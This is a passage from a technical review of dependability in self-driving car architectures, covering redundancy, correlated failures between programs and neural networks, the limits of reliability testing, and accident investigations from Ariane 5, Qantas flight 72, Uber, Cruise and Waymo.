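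Rushby recommends removing functions that a system does not need, partitioning its resources, and shutting down any unit that violates its requirements or assumptions. Shutting down a faulty unit contains the fault well when the other units can carry on, but it can do harm when one event makes many units shut down together, much as Waymo's cars stopped together because each waited for permission.

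Rushby's remaining proposal is resilience, which means building systems that adapt to problems their designers did not foresee. One way is to give units more autonomy, so that each can find another way to reach its goal and depends less on the others. But intelligent units may also work against the goals of the whole system. Rushby cites the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

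Sifakis raises the same concern about AI agents in 2026. He argues that even if designers have shown each agent to be safe, a large system of them may deadlock, livelock (the agents keep acting but make no progress), or become dangerous as a whole. He offers no experiment, but a junction where the traffic lights have failed shows how the first two could happen. Suppose four driverless cars arrive from four directions at the same moment, and each must give way to the car on its right. Every car has another on its right, so none of them moves and they are in deadlock. If each instead creeps forward after five seconds and brakes when it sees the others do the same, they are in livelock.

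Sifakis wants designers to prevent such situations before building the system, using an architecture between full central control and none. Like the designers of hybrid holonic systems, he favours some hierarchy but does not work out how much. If each car at the junction waited a small random time before trying again, one would usually go first without any controller. A traffic light would settle the order every time unless it lost power.

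## How far do reliability models and tests support the dependability claims?

Designers have to show that the finished car fails rarely enough, whichever arrangement of units they choose. The usual target comes from aviation, where engineers allow about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Kopetz applies it to aircraft and cars that have no mechanical backup. In his example, a single component fails a thousand times as often as the target allows for the whole system, so the system has to be more dependable than its components.

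*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres on German motorways in 2019. At 100 kilometres per hour, that is one death in about nine million hours, so the aviation target is roughly 110 times as strict for a car.

### The limits of testing

If a car fails at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that it completes *T* hours without failing is e^(−*λT*). Testers who have seen no failure can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *λ* once this chance has dropped to 5 per cent, which takes

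*T* = ln 20 / *λ* ≈ 3 / *λ*

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about 340 years, and a single failure would make the test longer. The roads and weather in the test also have to match those the cars will encounter in use, and a major software change requires restarting the test.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that quantifying reliability is infeasible for targets between one failure in ten million hours and one in a billion. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove bugs, but these models still required excessive testing.

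Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. Suppose an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, the assessor's probability that the next *s* hours will also pass without one is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

Ten million hours without failure therefore justify 50 per cent confidence that the car will run for another ten million hours without failure, but only 1 per cent confidence that it will do so for another billion.

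An assessor who already has strong reasons to trust the car can claim more, but the claim then depends mostly on those reasons. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) describes justifying such strong beliefs about self-driving cars as an unsolved problem. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and the calculation uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with that. The method keeps unfounded optimism out of the result, but it cannot supply the missing evidence. When *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extended the method, Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles autonomously, which is less than a million hours at 25 miles per hour.

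Testing works well for lower targets. Engineers can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour with 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred cars could drive in about four months. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more positively that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

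### Multiplying small probabilities

Testing can demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour, so designers hope to test separate units to that level and multiply the probabilities. If two such units fail independently, the probability that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the target.

Now let a fraction *β* of each unit's failures have a cause that disables both. If *p* is the probability that one unit fails in an hour, then

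P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + *p*²

With *β* at 12.5 per cent, the result is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, or 12,500 times the figure for independent units. The second unit cuts the original risk to an eighth, but the pair still misses the target by a factor of more than a thousand.

To meet the target, the two units may share no more than about one failure in 10,000. Testers would have to show that shared failures happen less than once in a billion hours, which again takes three billion hours of testing without a shared failure. Butler and Finelli therefore concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues likewise found that proving the correlation between two neural networks is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

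The multiplication also depends on how soon a failed unit is detected. If the car checks both units before every ten hours of driving, the chance that both fail within those ten hours is (10⁻⁴)² = 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If nobody checks for 5,000 hours, the chance that both fail in that time is about 0.24 per cent, an average of nearly 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, even though the units fail independently.

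### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem, and Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs, eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 130 inputs.

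Several of the programs made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers for very small angles when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others had unrelated faults that the same difficult inputs exposed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained a year earlier why independent work does not produce independent failures. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input *x*. For two programs written separately and a randomly chosen input,

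P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*)

If the programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is above zero whenever some inputs are harder than others, so the programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent. If 1 road scene in 100 is hard, a tenth of all programs fail on each hard scene, and one program in a thousand fails on each remaining scene, then a typical program fails on 0.2 per cent of scenes. Two independent programs would both fail on 4 scenes in a million, but the formula gives 101.

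Although the 1986 experiment used students solving an exercise, *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that researchers have repeated its finding in experiments for NASA, the nuclear industry and others, and in data from a programming competition with thousands of entrants. In these experiments, using different programs often brought a significant gain, but usually much less than if the programs had failed independently. It also matters whether the programs fail in the same way, since a voter accepts two identical wrong answers.

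### Neural networks that make the same mistakes

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the overlap in errors between pairs of small neural networks that recognised handwritten letters or small colour photographs. The correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together, was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing one network's structure, or the values its training started from, made almost no difference. Training the two networks on different letters lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.58. At that level, with each network wrong on about 10 per cent of letters, both are wrong on about 6.5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

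Training the networks with an extra penalty for shared errors could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks a three-dimensional digit from different directions was more effective, though the result was still far from that of independent networks.

Even a slight correlation between two perception networks greatly increases the testing they need. In the most favourable estimate by Gottschalk and colleagues, testing a car's perception directly requires 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost more than a trillion euros to label. Using two independent networks would reduce this to 52 million images, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

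Letters and small photographs are easy to recognize, so the figures for road scenes could differ. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) compared object detectors on driving-simulator images. They counted missed objects and false detections as errors, and calculated how often all the detectors in a group made an error on the same object.

| Detectors | Share of objects on which all were wrong |
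|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, two versions of one design | 15.6% |
| YOLOv8n on images from five cameras | 9.7% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, which have different designs | 9.6% |
| FCOS and SSD, the pair with the least overlap | 7.1% |
| Five detectors of different designs | 4.4% |

Adding one detector of a different design reduced the shared errors as much as adding four cameras. Even so, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR were both wrong on 9.6 per cent of objects, whereas independent detectors with the same error rates would both have been wrong on at most 3.4 per cent. Five independent detectors that were each wrong on a fifth of the objects would all have been wrong on 0.03 per cent, about 140 times less often than the five real detectors were.

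These were mostly small models in one simulated town, so the overlap is more informative than the error rates. The percentages also assume that the combined system always picks the right answer if any detector has it. A real car needs a rule for combining the detectors, such as accepting every object that any detector reports. That rule misses only the objects that all the detectors miss, but it also accepts every false detection.

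Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer errors than two networks processing the same image. For example, radar can still measure the distance to a lorry when low sun blinds a camera. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) accepts this for simple disturbances, but names three categories of fault for which it can fail. These include software faults that freeze or delay data before the car combines it, and outside disturbances that coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor. Errors from the second kind can look like ordinary clutter on the road, so a program that combines the sensor data may accept them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) advises engineers either to verify that channels are independent or to use a statistical model that allows for dependence.

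Errors also overlap outside driving. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten kinds of network on images that record many wavelengths of light. The networks differed clearly in overall accuracy, but seven or more of them misclassified 30 per cent of the pixels that at least one network misclassified. Errors overlapped more among the four most accurate networks than in the average pair.

Large language models behave similarly, which matters for the holonic transport system by Ashfaq and colleagues because such a model makes the decisions in every holon. Using models from different companies for the supervisor and the planner may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language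 Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so upgrading the models in both holons might make the holons less independent.

### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Bev Littlewood and John Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is valid. A complex channel A will certainly fail sometimes. A second channel, B, is simple enough that it may contain no design fault at all. Let *p* be the probability that A fails in a randomly chosen situation, and *q* the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one situation. Then

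P(both fail) ≤ *p* × *q*

Two failure rates cannot be multiplied in this way, because situations that are hard for A may also be hard for B. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the situation, so an engineer who finds a fault in B learns nothing about whether the present situation is hard for A. The formula is cautious because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

In the motorway car, A could be the learned planning unit and B its checker. If the planning unit gives an unsafe command once in 100,000 hours, and the checker has a 1 per cent chance of having a fault, the pair fails at most once in ten million hours. To lower that limit to one failure in a billion hours, an assessor would have to be 99.99 per cent sure that the checker has no faults.

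The assessor does not know *p* and *q* exactly, and the doubts about them may be connected, for example because both channels might follow the same mistaken specification. Littlewood and Rushby assign a probability *C* to such a common mistake, and the bound becomes *C* + (1 − *C*)*pq*. If *C* is larger than *pq*, it largely determines the result, however good the two channels are. Hardware wear-out needs a separate calculation because perfection here refers only to the design.

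The result supports the advice to keep checkers simple. A claim of probable perfection is at least plausible for the short, proven code of the certified-control checker by Jackson and colleagues. It is less plausible for the whole check, because a thin object can fit between the laser readings. A neural network with a measured error rate is certainly imperfect, so *q* is 1 and the bound is no better than the planning unit's own failure rate. Such a checker may still catch many errors, but engineers then have to measure how many and account for the failures it shares with the planning unit.

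### Four architectures in one model

Drago and colleagues numerically compared the four designs for a Level 4 motorway car: three channels with a vote, Kopetz's four systems, two layers with their own checkers, and AD-EYE, whose supervisor sets limits for the main channel. They modelled each design as a stochastic activity network, a diagram of states with a random wait before each change. A car starts in a working state and eventually reaches either a safe state (a controlled stop) or an unsafe one (a loss of control or another hazardous outcome). The model does not include repairs.

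| Assumption | Baseline | Other values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of a complex unit | 10⁻⁵ per hour | None |
| Failure rate of a simple unit, such as a voter | 10⁻⁶ per hour | None |
| Share of complex-unit failures that are independent | 87.5% | 80% and 95% |
| Chance that a failed complex unit sends wrong output instead of going silent | 30% | 10% and 50% |
| Chance that the stored minimal risk manoeuvre succeeds | 85% | 75% and 95% |
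| Rate at which healthy channels disagree, in the voting design only | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ per hour | None |

(In one passage, the paper gives the lowest share of independent failures as 85 per cent instead of 80.)

The team calculated results after 5,000, 15,000, 25,000 and 35,000 hours, and for the limit in which every car has stopped. A private owner who drives 300 hours a year takes almost 17 years to reach 5,000 hours, while a taxi driven 12 hours a day reaches 35,000 in eight years.

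| Design | Avoiding the unsafe state up to 35,000 hours | Average time before the car stops for good | Share of cars that end in the safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Best | Medium | Low |
| Kopetz's four systems | Second, after overtaking voting with low disagreement | Short | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Below both of these and voting with low disagreement | Short | Highest |
| Voting, low or medium disagreement | Good if low, poor if medium | Longest | Low |
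| Voting, high disagreement | Worst | Shortest | Higher than with less disagreement |

### Why the rankings differ

The two-layer design ranks first over the calculated periods, up to 35,000 hours, but does poorly in the long run. This is because the measure for those periods counts a car that is still driving as safe, while in the long-run limit every car has stopped and the result depends only on how it stopped.

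Suppose that by 35,000 hours, 60 per cent of the cars with a cautious design have stopped permanently, 10 per cent of them unsafely. Of the cars with a more persistent design, 30 per cent have stopped, 15 per cent of them unsafely. By then, 6 per cent of all the cautious cars have stopped unsafely, compared with 4.5 per cent of the persistent ones, so the persistent design is safer up to that point. If the unsafe shares stay the same until every car has stopped, the figures become 10 and 15 per cent, and the cautious design is safer.

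Kopetz's design is cautious in this sense because it stops the car after almost any failure. The two-layer car keeps driving after losing its second layer, and a voting car continues with two channels, so both run longer but with less protection against the next failure. AD-EYE also tends to stop at the first failure. Drago and colleagues suggest that AD-EYE ends safely slightly more often than Kopetz's design because it makes fewer emergency stops, which sometimes fail.

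The same explanation fits voting with high disagreement. The healthy channels disagree once in 10,000 hours on average, and the car then carries out its stored manoeuvre, which fails 15 per cent of the time. This design is therefore the worst over the calculated periods. But because the car stops so early, fewer component failures accumulate, and in the long run it ends safely more often than a voting car whose channels usually agree.

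### The surprisingly small effect of shared failures

When Drago and colleagues varied the share of independent failures, the proportion of cars that ended safely hardly changed, and more independence made most cars stop sooner. These results seem surprising because shared failures are supposed to defeat redundancy. The researchers explain that the parameter changes when failures happen but not how a design responds to them.

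In the model, a design with three complex units has independent failures at a total rate of 3*λs* and shared failures at a rate of *λ*(1 − *s*), where *λ* is 10⁻⁵ per hour and *s* is the independent share.

- With *s* at 80 per cent, the total is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and about 8 per cent of these events are shared.
- With *s* at 95 per cent, the total is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and about 2 per cent are shared.

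When more failures are shared, the first failure comes later, because one shared event replaces several separate ones. Shared events are also rare across the range. Even if they ended unsafely 20 percentage points more often than separate failures, moving from one end of the range to the other would change the proportion of unsafe endings by little more than one point.

Drago and colleagues tried only a narrow range of shared failures, from 5 to 20 per cent, so their result does not show that shared failures are harmless. The proportion was far higher in Nagao and Machida's simulator images, where about half of YOLOv8n's errors coincided with errors by RT-DETR. Drago and colleagues' model also uses the same probability of wrong output for separate and shared failures, whereas low sun could easily make both the doer and the checker overlook the same trailer.

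The other assumptions had larger effects. When failed units more often sent wrong output instead of going silent, the two-layer and voting cars ended unsafely more often, because they keep driving while failures accumulate. Kopetz's design and AD-EYE ran for longer, but this is not always an improvement. A silent checker makes the car stop at once, while AD-EYE keeps driving if its fallback starts to produce unsafe paths, because that failure goes undetected.

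The success of the stored manoeuvre had no effect on how long the cars ran, but it strongly affected how many ended their runs safely with AD-EYE and Kopetz's design, which use the manoeuvre most.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Drago and colleagues gave all complex units the same failure rate because they had no reliable data for setting different ones. This keeps the comparison fair in one respect, but it leaves out the main argument for a checker, that a simpler unit should fail less often than the one it checks. In the model, AD-EYE's supervisor fails as often as the full driving channel, even though the supervisor uses a simplified view of the road.

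The model leaves out repairs, which makes designs that keep driving after a fault look less reliable. If the owner of a two-layer car learned that its second layer had failed and had it replaced within a week, the car would spend little time unprotected. The two-layer design's poor long-run result therefore applies to a car that nobody maintains. The model also assumes that simple units fail only by going silent, so it excludes a voter or selector that passes on a wrong command. Fault-injection experiments on time-triggered networks showed that hardware needs independent guardians to come close to meeting that assumption.

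The model also assumes a constant failure rate, which suits worn memory cells better than neural networks. Neural network errors come in clusters and depend on the scene, which the model does not represent.

The numbers are preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with an industry working group, not field data. Such assumptions are common. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), for example, bases its calculations on an assumed probability of perception failure between one in a million and one in 10,000. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately. By that standard, AD-EYE's first-place ranking for safe endings is fragile, because it depends on how often a stored manoeuvre succeeds, which the paper does not measure.

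The assumed values allow a rough comparison with the aviation target. In Kopetz's design, the monitoring system goes silent, independently of other failures, about 6 times in a million hours. The car then carries out the stored manoeuvre, which fails 15 per cent of the time. This sequence alone leads to the unsafe state about 9 times in 10 million hours, or 900 times as often as the target allows. If the manoeuvre succeeded 95 per cent of the time, the rate would still be about 300 times the target. The model can therefore be used to compare designs, but it does not support a claim that any of them is safe enough.

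Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, a supplier of such systems. No design was best on every measure, so there is little sign that this interest affected the results. Drago and colleagues call the differences between designs indicative and note that nobody has checked them against a real system. Their most solid finding is a qualitative trade-off. A car that continues after a failure gains driving time but has less protection against the next failure.

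### Crash records from driverless fleets

Published crash data avoid many of these assumptions because they reflect interactions between the car's units, other drivers and the weather, including those engineers did not anticipate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They estimated that the cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, with a wide 95 per cent confidence interval of 39 to 99 per cent.

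This is good evidence that a driverless service can be safer than human drivers on the streets where it operates, but it is far from enough to show that the service meets the aviation target. At 20 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 2.8 million hours. Even no failures in that time would only show that the failure rate is below about one per million hours.

The data also cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the architecture. Waymo does not run an otherwise identical fleet without fallback units, so the comparison with human drivers mixes the architecture's effect with those of the sensors, trained networks, cautious driving style, maintenance, remote staff and choice of streets. The company changes its software regularly, so the miles come from many versions of the car. Most of the miles were on city streets, where stopping is much easier than on a motorway.

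Crash records provide the least information about fault containment when it works. If the planning computer fails and the fallback brings the car safely to the roadside, no crash is recorded. Needless stops are missing for the same reason. Waymo's 2026 account of the San Francisco power cut counted stopped cars but did not record which internal unit, if any, had failed.

A log of every unit failure would be far more useful for testing models like the one by Drago and colleagues. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 4,000 hours a year would drive 40 million hours in total. At the assumed rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, each type of complex unit would fail about 400 times a year. If 12.5 per cent of those failures were shared, the log would contain about 50 shared failures after a year, enough to confirm or correct the assumption. It would also record how often the stored manoeuvre succeeded. But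 the same fleet would have to drive for 75 years without a shared failure to show that two units share no more than one failure in 10,000.

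## What have failures in service shown about boundaries between units?

An investigator who has the recorded data and the program code can trace a single error from the unit where it began to each boundary it crossed. Official documents make this possible, in varying detail, for a rocket, an airliner and the self-driving cars of three companies, but accident reports cannot replace a log of every unit failure.

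### Two identical units on Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, sets out the findings of the inquiry board he chaired. The rocket carried two inertial units, which measure orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran on standby. The main computer steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles, using the active unit's data, and was meant to switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. The board established this sequence:

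1. Both inertial units were still running an alignment program that is useful only before lift-off.
2. The program calculated a value related to horizontal speed and tried to convert it into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion failed.
3. Each unit responded as its specification required, by shutting down its processor. The standby unit stopped first and the active one about 0.05 seconds later.
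4. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data.
5. The main computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the aerodynamic forces broke it up.

The alignment program came from the earlier Ariane 4. Engineers let it run into the flight so that a launch team could resume a countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took at least 45 minutes. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The units stopped about ten seconds before the program would have ended by itself.

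Engineers had found seven variables that could cause a failed conversion, but they protected only four to limit the processor's workload. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal value on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification.

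The error crossed three boundaries. Inside each inertial unit, nothing separated the alignment program from the vital calculation of the rocket's orientation, so that calculation stopped when the alignment program failed, even though alignment served no purpose in flight. The second unit offered no protection because it ran the same program on nearly the same measurements. The main computer could not distinguish a diagnostic message from a measurement. Stopping the error there would probably not have saved the rocket, since both sources of guidance data had already failed.

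Lions attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching off a unit and using the spare makes sense when a chip breaks, but in this case the fault was a design error, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working.

The board recommended turning off the alignment program at lift-off, adding trajectory data to specifications and tests, and confining an error to the task in which it occurs. Its account of the causes is unusually well supported, because investigators recovered both units from the debris and read their memory, and simulations with the actual flight path reproduced the shutdown. In full simulations before the flight, engineers had used software models instead of the real inertial units. The board concluded that including the real units could have revealed the error.

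### One wrong air-data unit on Qantas flight 72

The Ariane board also recommended that no sensor ever stop sending its best available data. One risk of this advice is that a faulty sensor may keep sending values that look usable.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with three air-data units. One of them began sending brief, incorrect values (spikes) in all its measurements. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the aircraft down, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes this sequence in *In-flight upset* (2011).

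The spikes that mattered were in the data for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle is too large, the wing loses lift, and lowering the nose is the right response. The flight computers had a filter for false readings, which the ATSB called "generally very effective", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. But the filter could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart.

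A simplified filter shows why the interval between spikes matters. If the true angle is 2 degrees and a reading jumps to 50, the computer rejects the jump, keeps using 2 degrees for 1.2 seconds, and then goes back to the current readings. A single spike has disappeared by then, but if a second one arrives just as the 1.2 seconds end, the computer accepts 50 degrees as real.

The aircraft's three units were enough to contain this failure, since the median of their readings (2, 2 and 50) is 2. The weakness was in how the flight computers combined the readings. The ATSB records that Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects it.

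Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the ATSB could not establish what triggered the spikes, and could conclude only that it was probably a rare internal or external event. The air-data unit's maker had not identified spikes as a possible failure, according to the findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. Airbus could still correct the filter, because engineers can design a receiver to tolerate any wrong value from one unit without knowing the cause. This is a practical advantage of containing errors at a boundary.

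The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down from this limitation in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so a test programme of realistic length was unlikely to find the limitation by chance. Engineers could have found it by feeding the filter pairs of spikes at different intervals, but only if somebody had thought of spikes as a failure mode.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

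The system in an experimental autonomous car detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the car struck and killed her, and tracked her until the crash, according to NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At 40 miles per hour, roughly the car's speed, a car travels 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it could stop from that speed in 27 metres.

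The error began in the program that classified objects, which never correctly identified the woman as a pedestrian and kept changing its label for her. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions were the information it needed most, because it takes two positions to show which way a person is moving. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, most of the width of a lane. The wrong labels would have mattered much less if the system had kept using her earlier positions regardless of the label.

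By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid it within its specified braking limits. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, during which the car travelled 18 metres, to prevent false alarms from making it brake hard. Delaying the response to avoid needless stops works only if the system recognises real dangers early.

Volvo's automatic emergency braking and the human operator were two further safeguards outside Uber's software. Uber's design switched off the Volvo system whenever the automated system was driving. If two controllers can command the same brakes, engineers need a rule for which has priority. Switching one off is a simple way to avoid writing that rule, but it also removes a check that does not depend on the other controller's labels. The operator was looking down towards her phone.

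Streetsblog's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reports that Uber had reduced its operators from two per car to one five months before the crash. After the crash, Uber returned to two operators, gave them more training, improved the tracking of pedestrians and cyclists, and enabled automatic emergency stops. Only the improved tracking dealt with the original error, while the other changes restored or added protection around the driving software.

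### A safety manoeuvre in San Francisco

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco caused further harm after a collision by attempting a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown them in front of the taxi, which was in the next lane and could not stop in time. Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash* describes how the taxi then tried to pull over, dragged the pedestrian forward, and stopped on top of them.

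Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* locates the fault in the collision detection subsystem, the software that classifies an impact and determines how the car responds. The subsystem classified the collision as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane is sensible after a minor side impact, because a stationary car may cause another crash, but this car had a person under it and should have stayed where it was.

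The units that planned and carried out the pull-over received a valid command. To reject it, they would have needed other information, such as whether anyone tracked just before the impact was now missing from view. A checker that compares the planned path only with visible objects could approve the pull-over, because a person underneath the car is not on the path ahead.

Cruise filed the recall in November 2023 and updated the software in 950 vehicles. According to the defect description quoted by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" when pulling over was not the desired response. Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That range is wide, and a single accident is not enough to confirm it.

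The motorway car has the same problem, because its minimal risk manoeuvre may be to drive to the hard shoulder. Its designers must specify what the car has to confirm about its surroundings before it moves again after a collision, and what it should do if it cannot confirm this.

### School buses and a whole fleet

American drivers normally must stop for a school bus flashing red lights while children get on or off. In September 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began setting off too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to an interaction between two functions, only one of which had changed.

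A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, but not the function that keeps a car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could compute that it was in the bus's way, and so it drove on. This might happen, for example, if the software predicted that the bus was about to move. Making way for a bus is normally considerate, but here it took the car past a bus that children were boarding.

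When the engineers changed the predictions, they did not protect some property that the older function relied on. In interface-contract terms, the gap was in meaning and behaviour, not format or timing.

All 3,067 cars had the same defect because they shared software. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September and later linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour. Nobody was hit. The shared software also let the company correct every car in less than two weeks, between 5 and 17 November, with an update that gives waiting for a school bus priority over making way.

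The correction did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote employee the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and it passed the bus after the employee answered "No".

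As in the San Francisco power cut, the software was uncertain and requested human help, but this time the problem was a wrong answer rather than a slow one. The car cannot distinguish a mistaken "No" from a correct one, so the request could protect against software errors only if the car also had some protection against human errors. It could, for example, have required a second opinion before moving, because waiting needlessly for a bus is far less dangerous than passing one wrongly.

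Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* includes a statement in which the company refers to more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the district. That number isn't enough to compare the two groups without the number of times each encountered a stopped bus.

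The causes of the later incidents have not been established. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns and conditions, which suggests that recognising the signals may have been a separate problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had fixed the defect in 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

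### Floods and closed motorways

Two recalls in 2026 concern roads more like the motorway in the running example. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads, its cars might detect a lane that was possibly too flooded to cross and slow down without stopping. The cars sensed the hazard adequately, and the fault lay in their response. In the second recall, the cars might enter a closed construction zone on a motorway and continue at speed. The remedy that NHTSA describes includes software to detect when a car is in such a zone, so the fault may have begun with a failure to recognise the closure, though the public summary does not identify which unit failed.

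In both cases, Waymo reduced the operational design domain before it had a software remedy. It tightened weather limits and updated its maps after the flood defect, and restricted motorway driving after the other defect. Such a restriction can protect passengers before engineers have found the faulty unit, provided the car or its operator can tell when the excluded conditions apply. Motorways are easier to exclude than floods, because the company can keep its cars off all motorways but cannot always predict where water will collect.

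### A boundary that held

The self-destruct system did work in the Ariane accident. When the boosters tore away from the main stage, the broken links triggered it automatically, "as designed" according to Lions. The rocket exploded at an altitude of about 4 kilometres, 1 kilometre from the launch pad, and the debris fell on an area that was nearly all mangrove swamp and savanna.

The guidance system's failure had become a failure of the whole rocket, and the self-destruct system limited it at that level by keeping the rocket from becoming a larger danger to its surroundings. A physical break triggered the self-destruct system, so it needed no data from the inertial units or the main computer, and the wrong data that misdirected the nozzles could not affect it.

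The evidence from the A330 is less clear. Australian Aviation reports that an air-data unit on a second Qantas flight malfunctioned in December 2008. This malfunction did not cause a second pitch-down, since the ATSB knew of only one caused by the filter's limitation. The filter may have contained the bad data, or the data may not have had the dangerous pattern.

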